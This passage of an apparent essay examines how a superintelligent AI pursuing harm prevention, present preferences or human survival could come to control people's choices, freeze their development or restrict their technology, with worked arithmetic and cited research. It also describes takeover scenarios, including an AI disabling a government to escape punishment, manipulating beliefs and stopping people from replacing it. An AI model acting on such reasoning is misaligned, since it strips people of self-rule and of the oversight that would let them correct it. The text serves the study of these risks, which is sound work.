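Earth is also a much larger share of the AI's resources at the beginning. It is negligible to an AI that already controls the Sun's output, but an AI that has yet to leave the planet depends on it for all its mines, factories and power stations. Waiting would also lose the AI resources elsewhere. In the discussion beneath *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its author estimates that every few years of delay put another galaxy permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. The option that uses the fewest resources might be to digitise everyone and rebuild them later. An AI willing to give up even less could start humanity again from genetic data and internet archives. The same discussion acknowledges that this would preserve the future of humanity but kill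 everyone now alive.

Thompson's simplest model seems to suggest the opposite, since people do best while they can still punish an AI. If the AI steals zinc, the government takes it back and cuts the AI's electricity or computing power, so the AI trades instead. But the AI in this model can only trade or steal. It can't disable the government first, which a patient AI would have reason to do if it expected to gain from being beyond punishment.

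The LessWrong post suggests that this stage could last for decades. The first AIs to match humans might be cautious enough to hold off developing anything smarter until someone knew how to do it safely. In the meantime they would have no overwhelming advantage over people, so there could be a war, or people might hand over control without one. A reader thought such AIs were unlikely to wait before developing smarter ones.

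People also have the most to bargain with during the transition. The post argues that humanity should use that time to put off building a rival, perhaps for 1,000 years. If delay loses one galaxy every few years, humanity would lose a few hundred out of 4 billion. People alive today would lose more, because they would miss any cures and longer lives that AI might have brought them.

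## How a duty to prevent harm grows into control over choices

An AI could also take over people's lives while pursuing a goal that almost nobody would object to, such as preventing harm. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) observe that most alignment work has concentrated on avoiding harm. They add that harm is easier to measure than a good life, and that avoiding it is easier to justify whatever values people hold. This goal becomes a problem if the AI also counts harms it merely allows, gives people's choices little or no weight, and keeps finding easier ways to prevent harm.

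### The arithmetic of a climbing ban

Suppose 10,000 people climb mountains, each has a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying every year, and each death takes away 40 years of life. In an average year, ten climbers die and 400 years of life are lost. A ban that cost nothing to enforce would save all 400, or about 15 days per climber. The ban is therefore the better choice unless the freedom to climb is worth more than about 15 days of life per climber per year.

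A climber who knows the odds and climbs anyway presumably thinks the climb is worth more than that. The ban is the better choice only if the AI uses its own lower value for the climb, or if climbers misjudge the danger, in which case the AI could just tell them the odds.

The same sum works for any activity. Let p be the yearly risk of death, L the life lost in each death, v the value of being free to choose, and c the cost of prevention, with v and c measured in days of life per person per year. The AI steps in when

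p × L > v + c.

If v is zero, only the cost of prevention protects anyone's choices. Governments leave many dangerous hobbies alone partly because inspectors, police and courts are expensive. If prevention costs the equivalent of five days of life per person per year, and a death still means 40 lost years of life, the AI has reason to stop any activity with a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 2,900. At an hour per person the threshold falls to about 1 in 350,000, and at a minute to about 1 in 21 million. As sensors and software make prevention cheaper, the AI controls more of life even though its goal stays the same.

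The AI would start to control diet early. A diet that shortens a fifty-year adult life by two years takes away an average of 14.6 days a year, the same loss per person as the climbing. If ten million people eat that way, they lose 400,000 life-years a year, a thousand times the total loss from climbing. Road travel with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, slightly below the American rate, takes about a day and a half a year from each person. Once the burden of prevention fell below that loss, the AI would have a reason to decide which journeys were necessary.

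Everyone who is born will fall ill, grieve and die, while someone who is never conceived suffers none of this. An AI that counted only harms could therefore prevent most future harm by preventing births. If its designers told it to count years of life instead, each birth would add about 80, and the AI would have a reason to press people into having children they didn't want. Either objective would give it a reason to control whether people have children.

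Bans also lead to more bans. Climbers who can't go to the mountains may buy motorcycles, so the climbing ban saves fewer than 400 life-years unless the AI controls motorcycles too. The AI might also find that stopping people from wanting to climb takes fewer resources than guarding cliffs, which would give it a reason to influence the films they watch and the friends they make.

Cheap technology can also make climbing safe, which is a good reason to doubt that control always grows as prevention gets cheaper. If a drone could catch anyone who fell, the AI would save the same 400 life-years without a ban, and it would prefer the drone if it gave people's choices even slight weight. But an AI that gave choice no weight would pick whichever method was slightly cheaper or more reliable, which might be the ban, since a ban needs no drones. Climbers might also feel that climbing with a guaranteed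 catch was no longer the thing they loved.

### Causing harm and allowing it

The best-known rule against harm comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Roger Clarke, who has written about robot laws, recounts that Asimov formulated his Laws of Robotics in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell, and that they first appeared in the story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires it to obey human orders except where they conflict with the First. Taken literally, these laws oblige a robot to stop any climber it can reach, even if she orders it to leave her alone, because the First Law outranks her order.

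In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn the First Law into something a program could follow. They defined a constraint called "dont-disturb", which names a condition that a software agent must never make false, even to carry out an order. Suppose a user asks the agent to free up disk space, the agent plans to delete a paper, and a constraint protects files that have no copy on tape. The agent must copy the paper to tape first or find another way to free up space, and if it can do neither, it must refuse. A weaker constraint, "restore", requires the agent to tidy up after itself unless this conflicts with an order.

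Weld and Etzioni's constraint covers only what the agent itself does. If a file that should be private is already open to everyone when the agent starts work, the agent has no duty to restrict access to it. An AI with a dont-disturb constraint against killing people would therefore leave the climbers alone, because it would not be causing their deaths.

This constraint would stop the expansion, but the model assumes that the agent knows everything relevant and that nothing else changes the world. A real AI might forecast the weather, sell ropes and run the trains to the mountains, so it would contribute to most climbing deaths. If it treated every such contribution as killing, it would have to refuse most of its work. The constraint works only if the AI distinguishes causing from allowing as people normally do, so that a shopkeeper who sells a sound rope has not killed the customer who falls.

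Weld and Etzioni also considered "vigilant" agents, which stop people from harming themselves. A primitive example is a message asking whether you really want to delete all your files, which leaves the decision to you. A stronger version would extend the constraints on the agent's own actions to those of a named person, or of everyone. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find this extremely annoying. They also thought the agent might tidy away work that someone was still using, because it wouldn't know what other people were trying to do, and might neglect its own work to keep looking for dangers.

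A superintelligence could probably guess people's plans well and watch for dangers while it did everything else. People would still find its interference annoying, but an AI that counted only injuries and deaths would ignore that.

### Worse off than what?

Most objectives used in machine learning score outcomes and ignore what caused them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the danger with Alice, who has invested $80 and expects to get back $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. A risk-averse assistant never chooses the extra $10, and a sufficiently risk-averse one cancels her investment, because it treats a loss from the market as no different from a loss it caused. An AI that treated climbing accidents as no different from injuries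 it caused would, by the same reasoning, ban climbing.

Their remedy is to measure harm against what would otherwise have happened. An action harms someone if she would have been better off had the AI taken a default action instead, such as leaving things alone. With a list of possible outcomes, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

Here a is the action the AI took, x the circumstances, y what happened, and ā the default action. The sum runs over every outcome y* that could have followed the default. P is the probability of that outcome, given what happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The "max" means that only cases in which the person would have been better off under the default count as harm.

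For example, half the people who catch a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so an AI that considers only survival has no reason to prefer either. But half of those killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient, compared with zero for the first.

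If the default is to leave the climbers alone, an AI that does so causes no harm, even though ten die. If it bans climbing, it benefits those ten and harms the other 9,990, who would have come home safely and now lose something they enjoyed. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the person's utility, where λ is how strongly the AI is averse to causing harm. The AI then prefers the ban only if climbing is worth less than about 15 / (1 + λ) days per climber per year. That is about 1.3 days when λ is 10, and about three and a half hours when λ is 100.

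Such caution need not reduce a treatment's benefit much. Applying the method to a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, with λ at 100, lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Accepting a treatment effect 2% smaller than the maximum could cut expected harm by 90%.

The protection depends on what the AI puts into U and on the default. If U covers only survival, as in the treatment example, a climbing ban does not count as harm, and raising λ makes no difference. Richens and colleagues allow the default to be a standard policy, such as normal clinical practice, where that is the natural comparison. If an AI's standard policy is to protect people from falls, then leaving a climber alone departs from the default and counts as harming her if she falls.

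In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) propose another definition of harm, which treats defaults differently. They object that under the method of Richens and colleagues, an agent that takes the default action can never cause harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction has clearly harmed the patient, they argue, but the formula gives a harm of zero. This matters for a guardian because, under that method, a ban that was its standard policy would be harmless by definition.

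Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. For them, an act harms someone if it leaves her below that level and choosing it over some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one. Failing to act can also be a cause, as when you promise to water a neighbour's plants and then don't. An AI that lets a climber fall has therefore harmed her if the default is that she lives.

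They don't give a general recipe for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as a strength. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he normally gets one and depends on it, but not in a European country where nobody expects to tip. This is sensible for waiters, but under an AI guardian the default could rise over time. Climbers wouldn't expect to be rescued in its first year, but they would after twenty years of rescues. Leaving a climber on a ledge would then count as harm, just as not tipping does in the United States.

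Another of their examples is closer to overriding a choice. A self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its makers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, the driver, and injures him. The other option the makers gave it, doing nothing, would have injured him more severely. Under the definition, the car therefore harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, and the makers can argue that they were justified. Bob insists that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the analysis includes alerting him as an option, the car did strictly harm him.

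An AI that thinks much faster than people could leave this option out almost every time. It could truthfully say that they would have been too slow, and each override would look justified. Whether it was justified depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the AI would judge using its own model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines one measure of harm relative to the agent's internal model. A climber stopped by the AI could not prove that she would have come home safely, even if she was sure of it.

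An AI could also measure harm by comparing the result with what a person would have achieved alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) does this for software that gives human experts a shortlist of possible answers. The software causes harm when an expert who would have been right without it is wrong with it, and the designers can keep the expected harm below a limit that the user sets. By this measure, taking a choice away from someone who would have chosen badly does no harm, so the limit wouldn't protect anyone's freedom to make mistakes.

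### Where to put the limit

One remedy is to raise v, the weight on choice in the original sum. Some philosophers count autonomy as part of wellbeing, and on that view any full count of harm includes v. A positive v limits how far the AI's control can expand. If being free to choose is worth one day a year, the AI leaves alone every activity with a risk below about 1 in 14,600, even if prevention costs nothing. If v is 20 days, it leaves climbing alone too.

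Someone has to pick the number, though, and one climber might give up two days of life for the sport while another would give up two hundred. Bans that pass the test separately could also together leave someone with hardly any choices, since losing climbing, motorcycles, wine or late nights might each matter little to them. An AI that was good at persuasion could lower v by convincing people that they had never much liked climbing.

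A side constraint, meaning a limit that the AI may not cross whatever good would come of it, would avoid these calculations. The AI could not override a competent adult's choice about her own life, however many life-years were at stake, so the ten climbers a year whom it could have saved would die. The constraint would have to cover deception and manipulation as well as force, because an AI that was still trying to reduce deaths would look for ways around it, such as pricing ropes out of reach or arranging for bad weather forecasts. It must also apply to the AI's own conduct, because an AI whose job is to minimise the overriding of choices by anyone might override one person to stop her from overriding five others.

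The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." This principle would let the AI warn climbers but not stop them. Mill also wrote that an official may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall in the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, the choice is his once he knows the danger.

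Richens and colleagues credit Mill's principle with inspiring Asimov's "zeroth law", under which a robot may not harm humanity or allow humanity to come to harm. But Mill's principle limits the reasons for interfering with people, while the zeroth law gives robots a very broad reason to do so.

Mill's principle would block most of the rules about diet and climbing but allow many rules about driving. It would restrain a superintelligence less than it would a Victorian magistrate, because few choices affect only the person who makes them and a superintelligence could trace more of the effects on others. A climber's fall endangers the rescue team and may leave her children without a parent. Mill argued that society may step in when someone breaks a definite duty to particular people, but should otherwise put up with the inconvenience. An AI that could trace how every cold spreads could treat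 any handshake as harm to others, so the principle would also need a minimum size of harm.

Addiction is a hard case because a person may not want what she keeps choosing, as with the many smokers who wish they could stop. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish between guidance a user consents to, by authorising a system to hold her to her own longer-term goals, and goals that someone else defines or enforces for her. If a smoker asks an AI to stop selling her cigarettes and can cancel the arrangement later, perhaps after a cooling-off week, the choice is still hers. But if the AI decides who counts as addicted, it could find some compulsion or bias behind almost any choice it opposes.

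Mill exempted children from his harm principle, since adults may protect them against their own actions. He also exempted whole societies that he considered backward, and thought despotism over them was legitimate if it aimed to improve them. The second exemption is indefensible as a judgement about people, and it would be disastrous as a rule for a superintelligence, which could consider all of humanity backward. Any exemption needs a fixed human standard, such as an age, and people must be able to outgrow the exemption.

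Future people can't consent to anything, and almost everything done now affects them, so a duty to protect them from harm could justify nearly any rule about energy, diet or births. The counterfactual definition of harm has the opposite problem, because it can protect them too little. Different policies lead to different people being born, so someone born onto a ruined planet may never have existed under another policy. She would then have no better life to compare hers with, and by this definition the ruin didn't harm her. Neither result is acceptable, and a separate rule for future people would have to state how much of the present generation's freedom it could override.

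Of these remedies, Mill's principle used as a side constraint is the strongest for competent adults. It rules out trading a small freedom for many life-years. It still relies on the AI, or whoever supervises it, to judge honestly who is competent and what counts as harm to others.

### What developers tell their models

Current AI systems have nothing like this power, but their developers already have to decide when a model should put someone's safety ahead of her wishes. One aim of OpenAI's published rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), is to prevent the models from causing serious harm to users or others. This goes further than Mill by including the users themselves, but it is narrower than Asimov's First Law because it concerns only harm that the models cause. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the general approach as helping users make their own best decisions.

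Other rules limit what a model may take on. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a September 2025 revision compared an AI agent to a consultant working under a contract, who may take only the actions and incur only the costs the client has agreed to. It also added a section called "No other objectives". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is not a goal for the models to pursue on their own initiative, out of respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom. An AI without a free-standing goal of reducing harm has no reason to seek out climbers.

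OpenAI's rules for its models become more protective where a person's judgement may be impaired. In October 2025 the company extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. Two months later it added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, which say a model should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that on 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the whole document containing these rules around five values. These include both harm minimisation and human agency, so how protective the models are will depend on how they weigh the two.

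In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the constitution for its Claude models. It says that when someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. This is close to Mill's view, except that Mill treats autonomy as a side constraint instead of weighing it against welfare.

Publishing rules for an AI model doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 20 prompts for each of 118 rules, and models judged whether each answer complied. When each company's model judged its own answers against the company's rules, the share rated compliant was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.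 The test used Anthropic's 2023 rules, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

One of the OpenAI rules required a model to try to prevent imminent harm without overstepping, passing judgement or prescribing a solution. Most models scored badly. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that the low scores came from a literal reading of the rule. Because it called for disclaimers and generic advice, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life.

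The study measures how well models follow written rules, not how often they override users. A chatbot that gets the balance wrong gives a climber an annoying lecture or fails to warn her about the weather, but she can ignore the chatbot and go climbing anyway.

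## How satisfying present preferences can stop human development

An AI that gave people what they want, instead of protecting them from harm, would not ban climbing. It would make climbers better ropes. But people's wants change over a lifetime, and a society's change over centuries. If the AI's objective is to satisfy the wants people have on a particular date, it has a reason to stop those wants from changing, because people with new wants would start to undo what it had arranged.

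### Four meanings of "what people want"

Stated wishes are what people say they want. Economists often infer "revealed preferences" from people's choices instead. By that measure, someone who says she wants to read more but watches television every night prefers television. Informed preferences are what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. Extrapolated preferences are what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and had developed further.

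*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses a man called Fred to distinguish what people ask for from what they would want if they knew more or had become who they hope to be. Fred asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. He says he wants box A and chooses it, but his informed preference is for box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and needs stopping, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he did, the murder would horrify him, so his extrapolated preference is that Steve should live.

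A stated wish reflects what someone wanted when they stated it, and a record of choices reflects what they wanted during the period it covers. An AI that keeps serving either one holds people to what they wanted then. Informed preferences add facts but may leave the person's values unchanged. A slaveholder in 1800 with perfect information about cotton might still have wanted slaves. Extrapolated preferences also start from the people alive now, but they include some account of how those people would develop, so they are the least likely to stop that development.

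An AI could also avoid tying itself to people's preferences on one date by asking them again every morning. It would then serve people as they changed, but it would have a reason to influence how they changed. For example, a music service that has to please you tomorrow can look for better songs, or it can get you used to the ones it already has.

### The people who never object

Suppose people today score "keep things as they are" 10 and "let society develop" 6, because they like their lives and find change tiring. If society did develop, the people they became would score the first option 2 and the second 12. They would look back on our way of life much as we look back on life before anaesthetics.

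An AI that acts on today's scores picks the option scored 10 over the one scored 6 and keeps things as they are. It might discourage research, keep school lessons the same and steer conversation away from unsettling ideas. People then go on giving the options the same scores. The people who would have objected never exist, so no one complains, and nearly everyone surveyed a hundred years later is satisfied. This is a form of lock-in, a state of the world that lasts indefinitely because nothing left in it can change it.

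*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller case based on *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen. A robot helps a human player who cares about the team's score and enjoys delivering plates but not onions. Doing a task makes the player like it more, and after delivering one onion the player would enjoy both jobs equally. A robot serving the player's starting preferences would block the player from putting an onion in the pot, even when the onion would raise the score.

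Asking the player again later might not help, because a person whom the AI has kept in one state of mind may repeat the wish to stay there. Each new survey would then seem to confirm that the AI was right.

### Whose scores should count?

The usual way to model an AI's decisions gives it one fixed scoring rule. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on θ, a person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change θ. Its objective over H steps is then a sum of terms like

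R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is what the AI does, s_{t+1} is the situation that follows, and R_θ is the score that a person in state θ would give. The designer has to decide which θ goes into each term. Using the person's state at the start, θ₀, throughout gives the freeze. Using her state at each moment, θ_t, gives the AI that asks every morning.

The table applies the eight standards that the paper compares to the two-option example over ten generations. It assumes that society would develop if the AI left it alone, and that people's scores would change after the first generation.

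| Standard | Whose scores count | Choice in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Today's people, for all ten generations | Keep (100 to 60) | Can lock people in |
| Real-time | Each generation's own | Develop (114 to 100) | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The last generation's, for everything | Develop (120 to 100) | Excuses any influence that people approve of at the end |
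| Natural shifts | Those people would have had without the AI | Develop (114 to 28) | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | Each generation's own, but the AI may not alter how preferences change | Develop, the only option allowed | May allow the AI to do very little |
| Myopic | Each generation's own, ignoring all later ones | Keep (10 to 6 each time) | Makes the AI less capable and still allows short-term manipulation |
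| Privileged | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every possible set, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Develop, by leaving society alone | Often allows only inaction |

Under the real-time standard, development scores 6 for the first generation and 12 for each of the other nine, which totals 114. Development wins only if the AI looks far enough ahead. Over three generations the two options tie at 30, and over two generations keeping things as they are wins by 20 to 18. An AI that planned only two generations ahead would therefore keep society as it is, even if it used the real-time standard.

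The natural-shifts, constrained and unambiguously desirable standards follow whatever would have happened without the AI. If society would not have changed, then under any of the three, the AI would keep it that way. After an AI had run the world for a century, it would also be very hard to say what would have happened without it.

The real-time standard favours development in the table only because the AI has two options. With more options, the AI might do something much worse. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob scores this at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes the theories, he scores seeing more of them at 100. Over three steps, turning him into a believer earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30, so the AI converts him. An AI with power over a whole society could do the same to everyone, and each generation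 would approve.

They then give the same numbers to Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but she is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. No rule based only on the scores can do both, because the scores are identical. Similarly, the figures 2 and 12 can't show whether the people of a developed society have learned something or been corrupted.

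Serving people's initial preferences does not always keep them as they are. In a case the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable, long after he had stopped wanting it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either risks bad influence or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful. Their cases are deliberately simple and assume that the AI knows everyone's scores and how these would change. In practice, uncertainty about these would make the choice harder. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends who are changing without a theory of how to do it.

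### Where the scores come from

Assigning these numbers may be a mistake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from something more basic, their values and reasons, and that these values may not convert into a single scale. Someone asked to compare today's society with one that nobody has yet imagined may have no preference between them. The 6 in the example would then exist only because somebody asked for a number, and an AI acting on it would settle a question that people had left open. The paper gives the example of an AI that manipulates people into particular careers or forms of society because its programming ranks those as best.

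Preferences are also hard to infer from behaviour, because people make systematic mistakes. The same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes, including the absurd one in which people try to get what they want least.

Tan and colleagues instead suggest having many AI systems, each aligned with the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant. Everyone affected would negotiate these standards. A good assistant does not stop her employer from learning things that might change his mind. The paper also describes an AI whose preferences have deliberate gaps. In the two-option example, this AI would work hard within whichever society people chose but would not rank one above the other, so it would have no reason to push them either way. Nobody yet knows how to build such an AI reliably at scale.

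The work on changing preferences, which shares an author with the critique, offers one reply. Carroll and colleagues prove that any standard for judging an AI's behaviour over time can be written as one fixed scoring rule, provided the rule can refer to the whole history. Scores can therefore represent respect for someone's growth. But the proof doesn't establish what the rule should reward, and Carroll and colleagues accept that scores may be a poor way to encode social norms.

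Agreed standards can also go out of date. Rules that everyone negotiated in 2030 would hold people to the values of 2030 unless they could renegotiate the rules, which people in a custodial outcome could do only if the AI let them.

### Predicting who people would become

Yudkowsky designed his proposal partly to avoid holding the future to present values. An AI would model humanity and work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. It would act where these wishes agreed. He suggests that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the year 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. If Americans in 1800 could have vetoed the future, much of what we now regard as moral progress would not have happened.

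In the two-option example, the AI would let society develop if today's people would score the options 2 and 12 after learning and thinking enough. It would do this even though they now prefer things as they are.

Yudkowsky adds that the AI should hold back where people's future wishes are unpredictable, contradictory, or beyond what people today could understand. He would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the course of humanity depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait. He thought of the result as emergency first aid for civilisation, and as a starting point that could replace itself with something better. He also wrote that he might abandon the idea within a year.

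The extrapolated wishes might never converge. Two devout people of different faiths might each think for a thousand years and become surer of what they already believed. Yudkowsky expected learning and reflection to remove many disagreements, and he hoped that the wishes of people who love everyone would add up while hatreds cancelled out. But he accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing. He also accepted that different reasonable ways of setting up the process might give different answers. Carroll and colleagues, who treat his proposal as an example of the privileged standard, doubt that a person has one true set of preferences for an AI to find.

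Another objection is that the AI could overrule living people in the name of wiser versions of themselves. Yudkowsky says it is a real possibility that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design because that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone. His main safeguard was that a "Last Judge" might approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI took over. He also thought that the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning. A person it overruled could not check whether it had predicted their wiser self correctly, and it could treat their protests as a sign of immaturity.

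The proposal includes a route back to self-government. As people became wiser, their votes would come to match their extrapolated wishes, and direct voting could take over. But the AI would use its own model to judge when that had happened, and if the model was wrong, direct voting might never return.

Even if an AI correctly predicted what a society would conclude after two centuries of argument, introducing that conclusion next week could deprive people of the argument that was supposed to change them. Yudkowsky guessed that people would not want the AI to do humanity's work, so he preferred a few limited measures.

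### The case for present wishes

The strongest case for serving present preferences is that they already include a wish to change. People take courses they expect to change their tastes, move abroad, go to therapy and hope their children will know better than they do. The score of 6 for development may leave this wish out. If today's people would add 5 points for a future in which their grandchildren could decide things for themselves, development would score 11 and beat the alternative. An AI that fully served their present preferences would then have no reason to stop them from changing.

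Serving anything other than present preferences also lets the AI decide who people should become. What future people want depends on which people come to exist, and a powerful AI would largely determine that. It could bring about people who give development a score of 12, or people who give lying still a score of 50, and in either case claim to be giving people what they want. The AI has not yet shaped the wishes of people alive today.

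Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people should accept his decision, because humans are too keen to interfere with others for their own good. He thought an AI needed different precautions because it could predict and manipulate people better than their friends can.

This defence depends on what today's people want. Some might weigh everything and still prefer no change, which is a good reason to leave their own lives alone but a much weaker reason to hold their great-grandchildren to the same choice. An AI might also fail to notice the wish for an open future, which people seldom mention in surveys because nobody has ever been able to stop all change. These problems are smaller if the AI treats present wishes as a side constraint instead of a target. An AI that may not remake people against their will cannot do to them what Bob's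 AI did to him, and it has no reason to preserve their scores.

### When opinions come back through the AI

The case for satisfying present wishes also assumes that people's opinions are their own. That becomes less true if people form their opinions by talking with an AI that learned from earlier opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this loop could entrench what people already think. The paper uses "lock-in" more narrowly than above, for a belief that has become dominant and very hard to change, and it focuses on false beliefs.

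Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and tells the AI her estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result, and users treat it as independent evidence although it already contains their own opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice, report more confidence, and hear that confidence back. Let λ₁ be the trust the AI places in each user and λ₂ the trust each user places in the AI, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own view. The group fails to settle on the truth when

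(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to meet the condition. Large groups meet it less easily than this suggests, because people give each voice less weight as a group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from other sources.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, playing people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. One was whether people should remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier. In each round, another copy of the model, acting as an expert authority, summarised everyone's views, and the simulated people updated their own. Opinions on Ginsburg began split between two camps, averaging about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds had clustered around 0.9.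 Opinion on all four topics ended near one extreme or the other. The simulation shows how language models respond to this set-up, but people might be more stubborn, and the simulated people received no new evidence that could have changed their minds.

The third part used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied they were, concentrating on those about morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.

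They also looked for sudden changes in trend when a new model version replaced an old one, reasoning that each version had learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates they could test. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences between users, the date and other factors. All six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

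Less varied messages are weak evidence of locked-in opinion. People might ask a chatbot about fewer moral topics and still disagree about them as much as before. Qiu and colleagues are not certain why variety fell after the updates, and say other changes over the same period could be responsible. They call for randomised experiments, perhaps using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

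## Why an AI that cares about humans might still restrict their technology and power

A superintelligence might also hold people back out of concern for their lives, because people who keep advancing might destroy themselves.

### The argument and its weak points

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The AI values human lives.
2. People with advanced technology can destroy themselves, or build a rival superintelligence that destroys them.
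3. The AI can prevent both cheaply.
4. Its objective contains little that counts against preventing them.
5. The AI therefore restricts weapons, AI research and any politics that would allow them.

An AI could restrict people's technology without holding them in contempt, much as governments forbid citizens to keep nerve gas, a ban to which few citizens object. But citizens can replace a government that forbids too much, while the AI would have a reason to stop people from replacing it, since its successor might lift the ban.

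"Valuing human lives" can mean several things. An AI that cared only about people alive now would need to look ahead about a century. If it also counted everyone who might be born later, it would have a reason to look millions of years ahead. An AI that cared only about the species continuing could settle for something like Tegmark's zoo.

Prevention carries little risk only if the AI is already secure, since a weaker AI might start a nuclear war by trying to dismantle the warheads. As with the climbing ban, the AI considers what people lose only if its objective includes those losses, so most of the dispute is about how strong a reason against prevention that objective gives it.

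### One chance in a thousand

Suppose that people in full control of their technology run a 0.1% risk of destroying themselves every year. The figure is only an illustration. If the risk never changes, their chance of surviving t years is

0.999^t.

That gives them a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and about 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

Now let r be the yearly risk and H the number of years the AI looks ahead. Let c be the share of each year's value that people lose by living under restrictions. People left free can expect about (1 − (1 − r)^H) / r years. If restrictions remove the whole risk, people get all H years, each worth 1 − c. The AI does better by restricting them when

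c < 1 − (1 − (1 − r)^H) / (rH).

With a 0.1% annual risk and a horizon of 1,000 years, people left free can expect to survive for about 632 years. The AI would therefore accept restrictions that took away up to 37% of the value of every year. The chance of survival is also 37%, but only by coincidence. The table gives the largest loss the AI would accept in other cases.

| Years the AI looks ahead | Yearly risk of 0.1% | Yearly risk of 0.01% |
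|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 99% |

An AI that looks ahead a century would accept only mild restrictions on humans, while one that looks ahead a million years would accept almost any human life that was better than none.

An AI that values self-rule might still restrict people if it looked far enough ahead. Suppose the restrictions end self-rule, and the AI counts self-rule as half of what makes a year good. It would then leave people free if it looked ahead 1,000 years, but restrict them if it looked ahead more than about 1,600. If it treated respect for self-rule as a side constraint, it would not make this calculation.

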